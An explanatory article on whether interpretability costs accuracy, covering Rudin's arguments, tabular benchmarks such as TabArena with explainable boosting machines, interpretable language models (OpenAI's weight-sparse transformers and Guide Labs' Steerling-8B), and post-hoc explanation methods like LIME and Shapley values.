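Rudin argues that a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is a myth, mainly on the basis of data with meaningful features. She writes that after such data is preprocessed, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex classifiers, such as deep networks or boosted trees, and much simpler classifiers, such as logistic regression or rule lists. She explains that the Rashomon set, the set of models with similarly good accuracy on the data, is often large enough to contain an interpretable model.

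Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, yet the three-rule list has similar rates of true and false positives on the Broward County data. This is good evidence against paying for a secret formula, but weaker evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand. Rudin notes that it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The earlier studies she cites are more relevant to the trade-off, because they found standard and interpretable learning methods about equally accurate at predicting recidivism, under many definitions of recidivism and for many types of crime.

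The credit-scoring company FICO provided another test in its 2018 Explainable Machine Learning Challenge. The organisers told entrants to build a black box that predicted credit default and then explain it. Rudin and her colleagues instead entered an additive model, which won the FICO Recognition Prize. She reports that interpretable models performed as well on these data as black boxes with explanations. This was only one data set, but the organisers chose it without expecting an interpretable model to do well.

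Rudin also describes a project in which readability seems to have improved accuracy. Her group was predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from messy records, including free-text repair tickets and cable accounts going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Reading the models let the researchers correct errors in the data and drop false assumptions about how the records had arisen, which improved the predictions significantly. Their most accurate final models were sparse. But an opaque model with added explanations might have exposed some of the same errors. In a medical case, where a network had learned to recognise the word "portable" on X-ray images, Rudin thinks even a black box with explanations would have revealed the problem.

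Rudin's objection to CART applies beyond Breiman's comparison. She argues that it is hardly fair to compare a procedure from 1984 with a deep network from 2018, when CART may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. But newer methods aren't always better, and Rudin mentions a 2017 commercial program for finding optimal trees that reportedly often did no better than CART. A fair comparison needs strong transparent methods that are tuned as much as the opaque ones.

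### Comparisons across many data sets

Several groups have tried to meet that standard with additive models. *GAM(e) Changer or Not?* (Zschech, Weinzierl and colleagues, 2022) compared five kinds of additive model with six traditional machine-learning models. Much the same team then ran a larger study, *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024), which tested seven additive models against seven common alternatives on 20 tabular data sets. The team searched extensively for good model settings and used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back part of the data for testing. This took 68,500 model runs, or about 245 for each combination of model and data set.

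Kruschel and colleagues conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data. This contradicts the belief that only black boxes can be highly accurate. Interpretable models could still perform modestly worse on average, or much worse on a few data sets.

An earlier comparison by Johansson and colleagues tested transparent and opaque methods on 16 biopharmaceutical classification tasks and did find an accuracy penalty for interpretability. According to *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Garouani, Mothe and colleagues, 2025), opaque ensembles were more accurate, but choosing an interpretable model usually reduced accuracy only slightly.

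Accuracy also depends on which transparent model is used. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares 16 of them on the entire Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a public collection of data sets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best at predicting numerical values. For classification, the ranking depended on the data set. The collection may favor symbolic regression because it includes well over a hundred artificial data sets generated from physics equations and other formulas.

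### Explainable boosting machines in TabArena

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continually updated benchmark, is the most thorough test of EBMs against strong opaque models. Erickson and colleagues examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Many of the rest were duplicates, too small, artificial or originally images. The 51 include the home-equity credit data from the FICO challenge, which has about 10,000 rows.

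The first release covers 16 kinds of model. For most of them, Erickson and colleagues tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, and combined several of the resulting versions into an ensemble. The developers of EBMs supplied the range of settings for them, and only EBMs were exempt from the one-hour training limit, which helped them slightly. Rudin's objection about CART is therefore weak here.

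TabArena ranks models by Elo, a rating system from chess. Each data set works like a match between two models, and if one model's rating is D points higher, it should win on a share of data sets equal to

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a web page that tracks benchmark results, reproduces the official TabArena ratings as of 10 June 2026. Random forests with default settings have a fixed rating of 1000, and a lead of 400 points means about ten wins for every loss.

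| Model, tuned and ensembled unless noted | Erickson and colleagues, 2025 | Codesota, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 1569 (RealMLP, a neural network) | 1673 (TabPFN-3, default settings) |
| LightGBM | 1532 | 1433 |
| EBM | 1292 | 1272 |
| Random forest | 1201 | 1171 |
| Linear or logistic regression | 919 | 962 |

In 2025, with tuning and ensembling, LightGBM's rating was 240 points higher than the EBM's, so it should win on about four data sets in five. With default settings, the two were nearly equal, at 1206 for LightGBM and 1202 for the EBM. Tuning and ensembling added 326 points to LightGBM's rating but only 90 to the EBM's. A developer without time to tune may therefore lose little by choosing an EBM over LightGBM, although CatBoost reached 1432 with its default settings.

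EBMs also rated above random forests, the black boxes that Breiman used to demonstrate the conflict between accuracy and interpretability. Linear models did far worse, so Rudin's statement that simple models often match complex ones holds up poorly for linear models on these datasets, at least without the preprocessing she had in mind.

Elo ratings reflect how often a model beats others, but not by how much. To measure the margins, Erickson and colleagues compared each model's error with the lowest error on the same data set. On average, the lowest error was 8.3% below LightGBM's, 14.4% below the EBM's and 30.6% below the linear model's. If the lowest error were 10, those averages would correspond to errors of about 10.9, 11.7 and 14.4. The percentages are relative, and for classification they refer to measures of how well a model ranks cases or estimates probabilities, so they can't be read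 as percentage points of accuracy.

The ensembled EBM is also less readable than a single one. Averaging several additive models gives another additive model for numerical predictions, but averaging their probabilities for yes-or-no outcomes generally gives a model that is no longer a simple sum. A user who wants one set of curves may therefore have to accept a somewhat lower rating than the table shows.

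### Foundation models and the widening gap

Between 2025 and June 2026, the gap between EBMs and the best single model grew from 277 points to 401, while the gap between EBMs and LightGBM shrank from 240 to 161. The smaller gap is weak evidence that EBMs are catching up with LightGBM. LightGBM's training time is identical in both versions, which suggests that its results come from the same runs and that its rating fell because it faced stronger opponents. The two models' June ratings also have margins of error of 30 to 40 points.

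By June 2026, according to Codesota, the four highest-rated single models were all tabular foundation models. Developers normally train a new model for each table. A tabular foundation model is a large network that has already been trained on many tables, often synthetic ones. It takes the new table's training rows as part of its input and predicts the outcomes for new rows without further training. In 2025 the best-known model of this kind, TabPFNv2, could handle at most 10,000 training rows, and Erickson and colleagues substituted a default random forest's results wherever it couldn't be used. Its overall rating of 1414 therefore understated its strength on small tables.

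Tabular foundation models have a moderate lead over boosted trees. *TabTune* (2025) reports that the lead is typically 2 to 4 percentage points of accuracy. In *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), TabPFN has an average score of 0.854 on 49 classification data sets, compared with 0.828 for XGBoost. Neither comparison includes EBMs.

The lead also depends on how the test cases relate to the training cases. TabArena splits each table at random, which suits a bank looking for fraud among past transactions. A bank trying to stop future fraud should train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, and a hospital buying a model built elsewhere needs a test on hospitals absent from the training data. TabArena excluded 68 data sets that met its other criteria because they needed a different kind of split, and kept 51.

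*Beyond IID* (2026) compares 11 models on 142 data sets, including tests on later cases and on unseen groups, such as new hospitals. Foundation models did best on small tables and random splits, and they remained competitive at predicting later cases on tables of up to 100,000 rows. Tuned boosted trees and conventional neural networks beat them on very large tables and on unseen groups. The only interpretable model tested was a linear one, so the results don't show whether EBMs perform better on unseen groups.

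In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) tried to make foundation models easier to interpret by replacing the last layer so that every prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes in the training rows. A user can then see how much each past case counted. The researchers measured how easy a prediction is to inspect by how widely the weight spreads, since a prediction that rests equally on five rows is easier to check than one that rests on five thousand. On 55 data sets, the altered models performed on par with existing foundation models. However, the layers that decide which cases are similar remain opaque, so the user can't see why a particular case counted heavily.

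### Model families, averages and named features

TabArena doesn't measure interpretability, so reading a trade-off from its ratings requires assuming that every EBM is interpretable and no set of boosted trees is. An EBM for the credit data has a couple of dozen curves, which a loan officer could look through in an afternoon. But another of the 51 data sets has 1,777 columns, and an EBM that used them all would be too large for anyone to work through.

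People can struggle to understand even small transparent models. *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable* reports a user study in which skilled participants could not reliably reproduce what small logistic regressions did, although they had all the parameters. They did much better with additive models made of straight segments, which predicted almost as well on public financial data. A benchmark that counted both as "interpretable" would not show this difference. Bell and colleagues avoided this problem by testing people's understanding alongside accuracy.

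Some named columns are also easier for people to understand than others. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, asked people to rate how well they understood the features in two data sets, one on customers who leave a telephone company and one on bodily signs of smoking. From the ten most useful features in each data set, the researchers kept the five that people understood best. Classification remained accurate, which suggests that developers can sometimes make a model easier to understand without switching to a different model family.

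Averages over many data sets are a poor guide to any one of them. Even with a rating 240 points lower, EBMs beat LightGBM on about one data set in five. A hospital can't learn from the rating whether its own records are among those, so it would have to try both methods. Rudin has proposed that organisations introducing a black box for high-stakes decisions be required to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task.

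The benchmarks also don't measure the benefit Rudin reports from New York, because everyone works with a fixed table. Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that better features could improve the predictions and change the ranking. Testing Rudin's claim properly would require giving matched teams the same raw records, assigning readable models to some and opaque models to others, and comparing the results after each team had revised its data.

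None of these results carries over to images or text. TabArena left out at least 16 data sets of handwritten digits or letters because specialised image models had made tabular methods obsolete for them. An additive model of a photograph would have a curve for each pixel's brightness, which would mean nothing to a reader. Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in accuracy on images. For images, she recommends a different kind of interpretable model, a network that classifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs. She reports that such networks are about as accurate as the ones they derive from. Users can see the comparison, but the network still has to learn the features used to make it. Language models also have to learn their own features from tokens, so making them interpretable means changing what they learn internally.

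## Language models trained to be interpretable

The most direct way to measure how much interpretability reduces a language model's performance is to train models with and without an interpretability constraint, then compare their pretraining loss or the computation they need to reach the same loss. Researchers at OpenAI and at the company Guide Labs have both run such experiments. OpenAI's group found a very large performance penalty and Guide Labs a small one, mainly because the two groups wanted different things from an interpretable model.

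Other designs are older or smaller. Tracr compiles human-written code into a transformer, the standard network for language models, so the weights are understandable because they come from that code instead of training. According to Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, another group changed the function that each neuron computes, and more neurons then responded to a single recognisable concept, with no loss of performance. Backpack language models give each token several readable "sense vectors", and PRISM builds each prediction from a few prototypes, each tied to a group of similar training examples. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, survey several of these designs and note that they operate at a much smaller scale than the Guide Labs model presented in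 that paper.

### Setting most weights to zero

In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron connects to thousands of others and can help represent many concepts at once. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) removed most of these connections during training, leaving each neuron with only a few. This makes it harder for the model to spread a concept across many neurons.

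The OpenAI group trained small transformers, mostly with eight layers, on Python code. After every update, the training program keeps the largest entries in each weight matrix and sets the rest to zero. A zeroed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use, and the program gradually lowers the number allowed to be nonzero, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. The group also kept about three quarters of the activations at zero. They left one part of the model dense, a table of how strongly each token predicts the next, because a person can read it directly and the sparse weights then don't have to store common pairs.

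To measure interpretability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it uses earlier code to work out whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or part of the network, that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between nodes.

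A pruning program finds the circuit by attaching an on-off switch to every node and training the switches to minimise

(error on the task) + c × (number of nodes switched on)

where c sets how strongly the program favours small circuits. Switching a node off freezes it at its average activation over the training text. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The interpretability score is the average number of edges in these circuits over the 20 tasks (a geometric mean), and a lower number is better.

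Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with similar pretraining loss and found that the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. They also ran the test in reverse, removing only the circuit, and performance on the task collapsed. The circuits are therefore both sufficient and necessary for these tasks, at least by this method of removal.

### A circuit that closes a string

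The circuit for the quotation mark task has 12 nodes and 9 edges, small enough to describe in full. For example, if the code contains an opening bracket and a double quotation mark followed by some text, the model must choose between a double and a single mark to close the string.

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron becomes active on an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
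2. In layer 10, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find where the string opened. It copies the second neuron's signal from there to the current position.
3. A positive signal raises the score of the double mark, and a negative signal that of the single mark.

The components in this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The others presumably serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes keep exactly the same meaning across all the training text.

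A second circuit gave a stronger test, because the researchers could use their understanding of it to make a prediction. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is nested inside another. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding tokens, so the signal should get weaker as the text gets longer. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability also failed, which suggests that they use a similar method.

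The researchers analyzed three circuits by hand, which took about a day each. They chose these circuits because they looked simple. The two more complicated ones have many more outside connections, and the researchers doubt that anyone could trace them without knowing the task beforehand. They also acknowledge that their removal test is fairly lenient. A stricter test would replace each supposedly irrelevant node with values it takes on other texts instead of its average, and in early trials this test was much harder for the circuits to pass.

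### What sparse weights cost

For a model of fixed total size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but raises the pretraining loss. Gao and colleagues improved both by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. A wider model has more possible connections to choose from and fewer nonzero ones per neuron. However, they have not managed to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger.

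The improvement from widening requires much more computing. According to Gao and colleagues, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computing, in training and in use, than dense models of comparable ability. Their comparison of circuits at equal pretraining loss doesn't account for this difference, because the sparse model needed far more computing to reach that loss. On a fixed budget, a developer would get a higher loss from a sparse model than from a dense one.

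Models with mostly zero weights are inefficient partly because of the hardware. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix do not form such blocks. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on its circuits for block multiplication and about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits. Gao and colleagues report in an appendix that the general-purpose circuits are still the better choice when fewer than 1% of the weights are nonzero, because they can skip the zeros. Skipping zeros helps less in training, because working out which weights to change still requires multiplying two dense matrices, and the optimiser keeps running averages for every weight, including those at zero.

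Better software could therefore make sparse models more efficient to train, but the group does not expect the inefficiency to disappear. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place, which leaves less room for arithmetic. They conclude that nobody will be able to use this method to train an interpretable model as capable as the leading models.

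### Explaining one weight at a time

A small circuit shows what some weights do in one task, but the same weights may do something else in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim asked how many individual weights have one short explanation that holds across all of a model's training text. They tested OpenAI's sparse code model, two models by Drori that share an architecture but differ in sparsity, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model.

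For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then looked at those places and proposed up to 100 rules for when the weight matters, each written as a short Python function. One rule might be that the current token is a number between 200 and 210. To score a rule f, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies, and computed

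recovery(f) = 1 − (loss with the weight only where f holds − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They also computed the recovery for the opposite rule, which keeps the weight only where f does not hold. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss from 1.2000 to 1.2010. Restoring it where the rule holds lowers the loss to 1.2002, a recovery of 80%. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 1.2009, a recovery of 10%. The rule's score is the lower of 80% and 90% (100% − 10%), so it scores 80% and passes the 75% threshold. A rule that holds at more than half of all positions fails automatically.

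Since a rule may fit one sample of text by luck, the researchers tested each winning rule again on ten new samples.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text | Weights that pass reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 0.4% |

These percentages exclude zero weights, which need no explanation. The abstract gives a higher range for sparse models, 12 to 31%. The fairest comparison is between Drori's two models, where sparsity raised the reliable rate about sixfold. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed.

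This supports OpenAI's finding that sparsity makes a network easier to understand, using a different measure and partly different models. But at least 85% of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable explanation. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because a rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. And the test covers only weights in the MLP layers, not attention.

In Drori's sparse model, a sparse core feeds a dense output stage. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim write that this design recovers more of the lost ability than making the whole model sparse. The lower share of explained weights in Drori's model might suggest that the design makes a model harder to interpret, but the two sparse models also differ in training text and degree of sparsity.

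### Bridges to ordinary models

Since sparse models need too much compute to replace ordinary ones, Gao and colleagues tried using them to help interpret an existing dense model. They train a sparse model and connect it to the dense one with "bridges", one before each attention block and each MLP block. Each bridge has an encoder, which converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which converts them back. Training rewards accurate conversion. It also combines the two models, with one computing the early layers and the other computing the rest, and rewards output close to the dense model's.

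The group tested this on a four-layer dense model. They gave it a string that opened with a double quotation mark, found the channel in the sparse model that records the type of mark, and set that channel to its value for a single mark. When they sent this change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second test, they changed a channel that records whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model's predictions moved in the expected direction, but less steeply.

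Bridges don't change the dense model's accuracy, but they require training a second, sparse model, whose circuits may describe the dense model poorly. Two successful edits in a tiny model are weak evidence that the circuits describe the dense model well. To reduce the computing required, Gao and colleagues suggest training a sparse model only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

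### Steerling-8B and its concept module

Guide Labs took a different approach, derived from concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020 for classification. For example, a model that grades arthritis from a knee X-ray might first estimate how narrow the joint is and whether there are bone spurs, then compute the grade from those estimates alone. This works when experts can list the relevant concepts in advance. Later versions for generating data added a channel of unnamed concepts, because no list covers everything.

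Madsen and colleagues first had to produce a list of concepts for text in general. A language model tagged 44 million passages, producing 14 million distinct tags. Software grouped similar tags, and a language model named the groups and merged near-duplicates. This left a library of 33,732 concepts, including "academic and commercial publishing". A smaller model then used the library to label about 11 billion passages of training text.

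The result is Steerling-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters. It is a diffusion language model, which learns by filling in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens. After the last of its 32 layers, an ordinary model would convert the final list of numbers, h, straight into scores for each token. Steerling first splits h into three parts:

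h = k + u + ε

Here k is the sum of the named concepts that the module detects, each multiplied by a strength between 0 and 1. The second part, u, is a similar sum over 101,196 unnamed concepts, which the model develops without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever the first two fail to capture. At most 32 named and 128 unnamed concepts can be active for a token in the finished model. Because the final conversion is linear, the score of any token y is exactly

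k·W_y + u·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y is the set of weights for that token. A user can therefore see how many points each concept added to a word's score, and can push the model towards a concept or away from it.

The labels indicate that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, but not where. The module estimates a probability p_t for each token and combines them as 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…, the probability that the concept occurs at least once. For example, if a passage has ten tokens with a probability of 10% each, its combined probability is 65%. Training compares this combined probability with the label.

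Even when a sum of concepts is exact, the concepts' names can be misleading. For example, Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender. To discourage this, they replaced the model's own estimates with the correct labels in part of the training. Phasing out this replacement in a smaller test model did not affect its ability, but it left the concepts' names a worse match for the words they promote. A language model rated the match at about 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.7 when the replacement was kept. In this test, the replacement therefore made the names more accurate without reducing the model's ability.

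They also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For 100 concepts, nine annotators saw only the words that were unusually common in passages with that label. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they did not in 17%. The rest were borderline. In a second round, eight annotators rated possible names for 34 concepts without knowing who or what had written them. On a five-point scale, the library's names averaged 3.98, names by other annotators 3.50, and names borrowed from related concepts 2.72 or 2.08.

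This shows that most of the names suit the passages they label, but the study did not involve Steerling's outputs. The annotators did not use the model's explanations to predict its behaviour or catch a mistake. Experiments in which a user strengthens a concept provide more direct evidence that the concepts affect the output. In an early test of 72 concepts, about a third never became active, however much the researchers strengthened them. After the researchers added training for this, the model scored higher on both expressing the intended concept and text quality.

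### Does the cost grow with scale?

To measure the cost, Madsen and colleagues trained four families of models. Two were ordinary next-token models, with and without the concept module, and two were diffusion models, again with and without it. Each family had four computing budgets, with four to six model sizes at each. They found the best size for each budget and fitted the lowest loss L to a power law

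L = a · C^α

where C is the amount of computing. The exponent α is negative, because more computing lowers the loss. If the module made the loss higher by the same proportion at every scale, it would increase a and leave α unchanged. If the penalty grew with scale, α would move closer to zero.

| Family | Exponent for loss | Fall in loss when computing rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token | −0.060 | 12.9% |
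| Next-token with concepts | −0.070 | 14.9% |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | 11.5% |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | 15.3% |

The exponent moved further from zero in both pairs, but Madsen and colleagues do not believe what this implies, which is that the concept module harms performance less as models grow and that models with concepts eventually overtake those without. The library is the same size in every model, so it makes up 89% of the parameters in the smallest one. They think this wastes capacity and raises the loss of the small models, which makes the improvement with size look steeper than it is.

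Steerling-8B's loss supports their explanation, because the rapid improvement among the small diffusion models did not last at its scale. Extending the power law from those models predicts a loss of about 2.25 for a model trained with as much computing as Steerling, but Steerling's actual loss was 2.72. A more flexible formula, which allows the loss to level off, predicted 2.61.

Adding concepts also raised the exponent that describes how fast the best number of parameters grows with the amount of computing, from 0.528 to 0.621 for next-token models and from 0.632 to 0.686 for diffusion models. With ten times the computing, the best next-token model should be 3.4 times as large without concepts and 4.2 times as large with them. This affects how a developer should divide computing between model size and training text, but does not by itself make the model worse.

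The company calls the overall effect "a small, fixed per-backbone offset, not a scaling tax," which is too strong because the offset is in the exponents, and even a small difference between exponents compounds as compute increases. The runs show no sign of a growing penalty, but the handicap of the smallest models could hide one. The compute budgets also cover a narrow range. Madsen and colleagues speak of three orders of magnitude, but the largest budget is only about 50 times the smallest, and Steerling used roughly 250 times the largest. They report no model of Steerling's size trained the same way without concepts, which would have settled the question at that scale.

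The module's size is a smaller concern. It makes up 4% of Steerling's parameters, and with the same library its share would fall below 1% in the largest models, because the rest of the network grows faster. But the company hopes to reach millions of concepts. Each named concept takes two lists of 4,096 numbers, so a million of them would need about 8 billion parameters, as many as Steerling has now in total.

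### Steerling against other models

On seven standard benchmarks, Steerling's average score is about 10% below that of six open models of similar size, each trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing. The six include two older models that score below Steerling and four that score well above it. The gap is wider after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests. The second column below uses a different set of six benchmarks.

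| Model | Base model, average score | After instruction tuning, average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 51.6 | 33.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 48.2 | 27.9 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 49.3 | 37.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 60.0 | 55.4 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 60.4 | not reported |
| LLaDA 8B | 61.8 | 54.7 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 67.3 | 51.7 |

In the second column, Steerling scores 26% below the average of its peers. These peers all date from 2025 or earlier, so the comparison does not show how an interpretable model would compare with current models.

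This comparison is also a poor measure of how much interpretability reduces performance, because the models differ in many other ways. Steerling was trained with less compute and saw little mathematics or code in its main training run. A badly chosen schedule for hiding tokens also damaged its general knowledge, and a later stage of training only partly made up for these problems. Some of the gap is therefore unrelated to concepts, but Steerling might not catch up even with the same training budget as the other models.

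Guide Labs has a commercial interest in the answer because its business is interpretable models, including Steerling, which it offers through a product called Clarity. It also produced the benchmark scores and scaling results reported here. It has released the model, so outsiders can check the scores and the concept explanations, but they would have to train the four families again to check the claim about scale.

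### How much bypasses the named concepts

On average, 87.6% of Steerling's prediction comes from concepts and 12.4% from the remainder. After instruction tuning, the shares are 89.3% and 10.7%. The concept share includes both named and unnamed concepts, and Madsen and colleagues do not give a separate figure for the named ones. At least 12% of a typical prediction by the base model therefore comes from outside the named concepts, and the true share could be much higher. An unnamed concept may be meaningful, but somebody has to study it before it explains anything.

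The company's percentage can also make the remainder look less important, because the company adds up the sizes of the three contributions and ignores whether they are positive or negative. Suppose the named concepts add 5 points to a word's score, the unnamed ones subtract 4, and the remainder adds 1. Concepts then account for 9 of 10 points, or 90%. But the word's final score is 2, and without the remainder it would have been 1.

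Madsen and colleagues tried leaving the remainder out, but decided to keep it after testing a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Without the remainder, the model's loss was higher from the start and stayed higher. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right ending for a passage, levelled off at about 31% instead of 36%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model lost nearly half of its advantage over chance.

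### Why one cost is steep and the other small

OpenAI's group calls a model interpretable if a person can trace how it performs a task, from input to answer, through individual neurons and weights. Guide Labs calls a model interpretable if it can reliably attribute an output to parts of the prompt, to concepts and to similar training passages. Madsen and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the whole model is understandable. A user may learn that the concept "academic and commercial publishing" raised the score of a word, but not how 32 dense layers computed the concept's relevance.

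The two requirements restrict a model to very different degrees. OpenAI's limits every weight matrix in the network. Steerling's three parts, including the remainder, add up to exactly the h that the module started with, so the split does not restrict what the model can compute when it is in use. In learning theory terms, the set of interpretable models is then almost as large as the set of all models, so there is little reason to expect a large loss of accuracy. Any drawbacks come from the extra parameters and from training, which has to fit the concept labels as well as predict text, and which sometimes switches the remainder off. When Guide Labs removed the remainder permanently, which did restrict what the model could compute, performance fell clearly, even though the model could still use unnamed concepts.

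The groups also report the performance penalty in different units. These can be roughly converted using Guide Labs' next-token models without concepts, which needed ten times the computing to lower their loss by 12.9%. At that rate, a method that wastes 99% of its computing would have a loss about 32% higher, and one that wastes 99.9% would have a loss about 51% higher. OpenAI's models are much smaller and trained only on code, so these percentages are only a guide to the size of the difference. Some of OpenAI's penalty comes from running sparse models on processors designed for dense ones. Steerling does not have this problem because its layers are dense.

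A fairer comparison would apply the same measure to both models, for example by pruning Steerling to find its circuits for OpenAI's 20 tasks. Steerling's training does not encourage small circuits, so its circuits would probably be about as large as an ordinary model's. OpenAI's sparse models have no built-in names for their features, and Gao and colleagues had to work out by hand what each node in a circuit was doing.

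## Tests of whether added explanations describe the model

Instead of training a model to be interpretable, a developer can train an ordinary one and explain it afterwards. This leaves the model's accuracy unchanged, but the explanation may describe the model wrongly. Rudin argues that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong about some inputs, because one that matched the model on every input would be equivalent to it and make the original unnecessary. If an explanation agrees with the model on 90% of inputs, a user who can't tell which 10% it gets wrong has little reason to trust it on the rest.

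An explanation can also match the predictions but give the wrong reasons. Rudin suspects that this happened in a dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores, found that their model used race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. But COMPAS seems to be nonlinear. If the score varies nonlinearly with age, a linear model misses part of age's effect, and race, which correlates with age in the data, can account for some of what is missed. COMPAS may therefore not use race at all. Rudin prefers to call such models "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

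*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that science uses many simplifications that are helpful despite being false in places. On this view, an approximate explanation can still give understanding if its users know where and how it departs from the model. Transparent models, too, only approximate the world. But when a transparent model misrepresents the world, its predictions go wrong and somebody may notice, whereas an error in an explanation leaves the model's predictions unchanged and shows up only if somebody tests for it.

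Rudin's argument is strongest against explanations that try to reproduce all of a model's predictions. A narrower statement, such as "the model would have refused this applicant at any income below $30,000", can be entirely true even though it leaves out nearly everything else about the model. The acceptable amount of error also depends on the explanation's purpose. An explanation that is right for 90% of applicants may be good enough to check whether a lender's model relies heavily on postcodes, but not to tell one applicant why they were refused.

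Even a faithful explanation may not help a scientist use the model to understand the world. According to *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026), a faithful description of a reliable model can show which features are associated with an outcome. This gives some understanding of the subject but does not explain why the outcome occurs.

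### LIME, Shapley values and saliency maps

Most post-hoc explanations of single predictions are feature attributions, which give each part of the input a score for its influence. LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in 2016, gets these scores by altering the input. To explain why a model calls a film review negative, it works as follows:

1. Make about 1,000 copies of the review, each with some words deleted at random.
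2. Run the model on every copy and record its predictions.
3. Give more weight to the copies that are closest to the original.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the recorded outputs from which words are present.

The linear model's weights are the explanation. A large negative weight on "tedious" means that, among these copies, the prediction was more negative when that word was present. LIME uses only the inputs and outputs of the model it explains, so it works on any model you can query.

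Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. When they are used to explain a model's prediction, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between that prediction and the average prediction. Suppose a lender's model predicts a 40% risk of default for an applicant with missed payments and a low income. To find the risk when a feature is unknown, a program averages the model's predictions over other applicants' values for that feature.

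| What the model knows about the applicant | Average predicted risk |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Missed payments only | 20% |
| Low income only | 14% |
| Both | 40% |

If the program reveals the missed payments first, they add 10 points, and the low income then adds 20. In the opposite order, the low income adds 4 points and the missed payments add 26. Each factor's Shapley value is the average of the points it adds in the two orders, which is 18 for missed payments and 12 for low income. The two values sum to 30 points, the difference between 10% and 40%.

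With d features, the value of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S))

The sum runs over every set S of the other features, and v(S) is the model's average prediction given only the features in S. The fraction in square brackets is the share of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. Ten features have 1,024 subsets and a hundred have about 10³⁰, so programs estimate the values from a sample. Kernel SHAP (2017) fits a weighted linear model much as LIME does, but with weights chosen so that the coefficients approximate Shapley values.

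The Shapley values in the example are exact, but they don't show that the two features interact. Separately, the features add 10 and 4 points. The other 16 points appear only when both features are present, and Shapley values give each feature half of them, for totals of 18 and 12.

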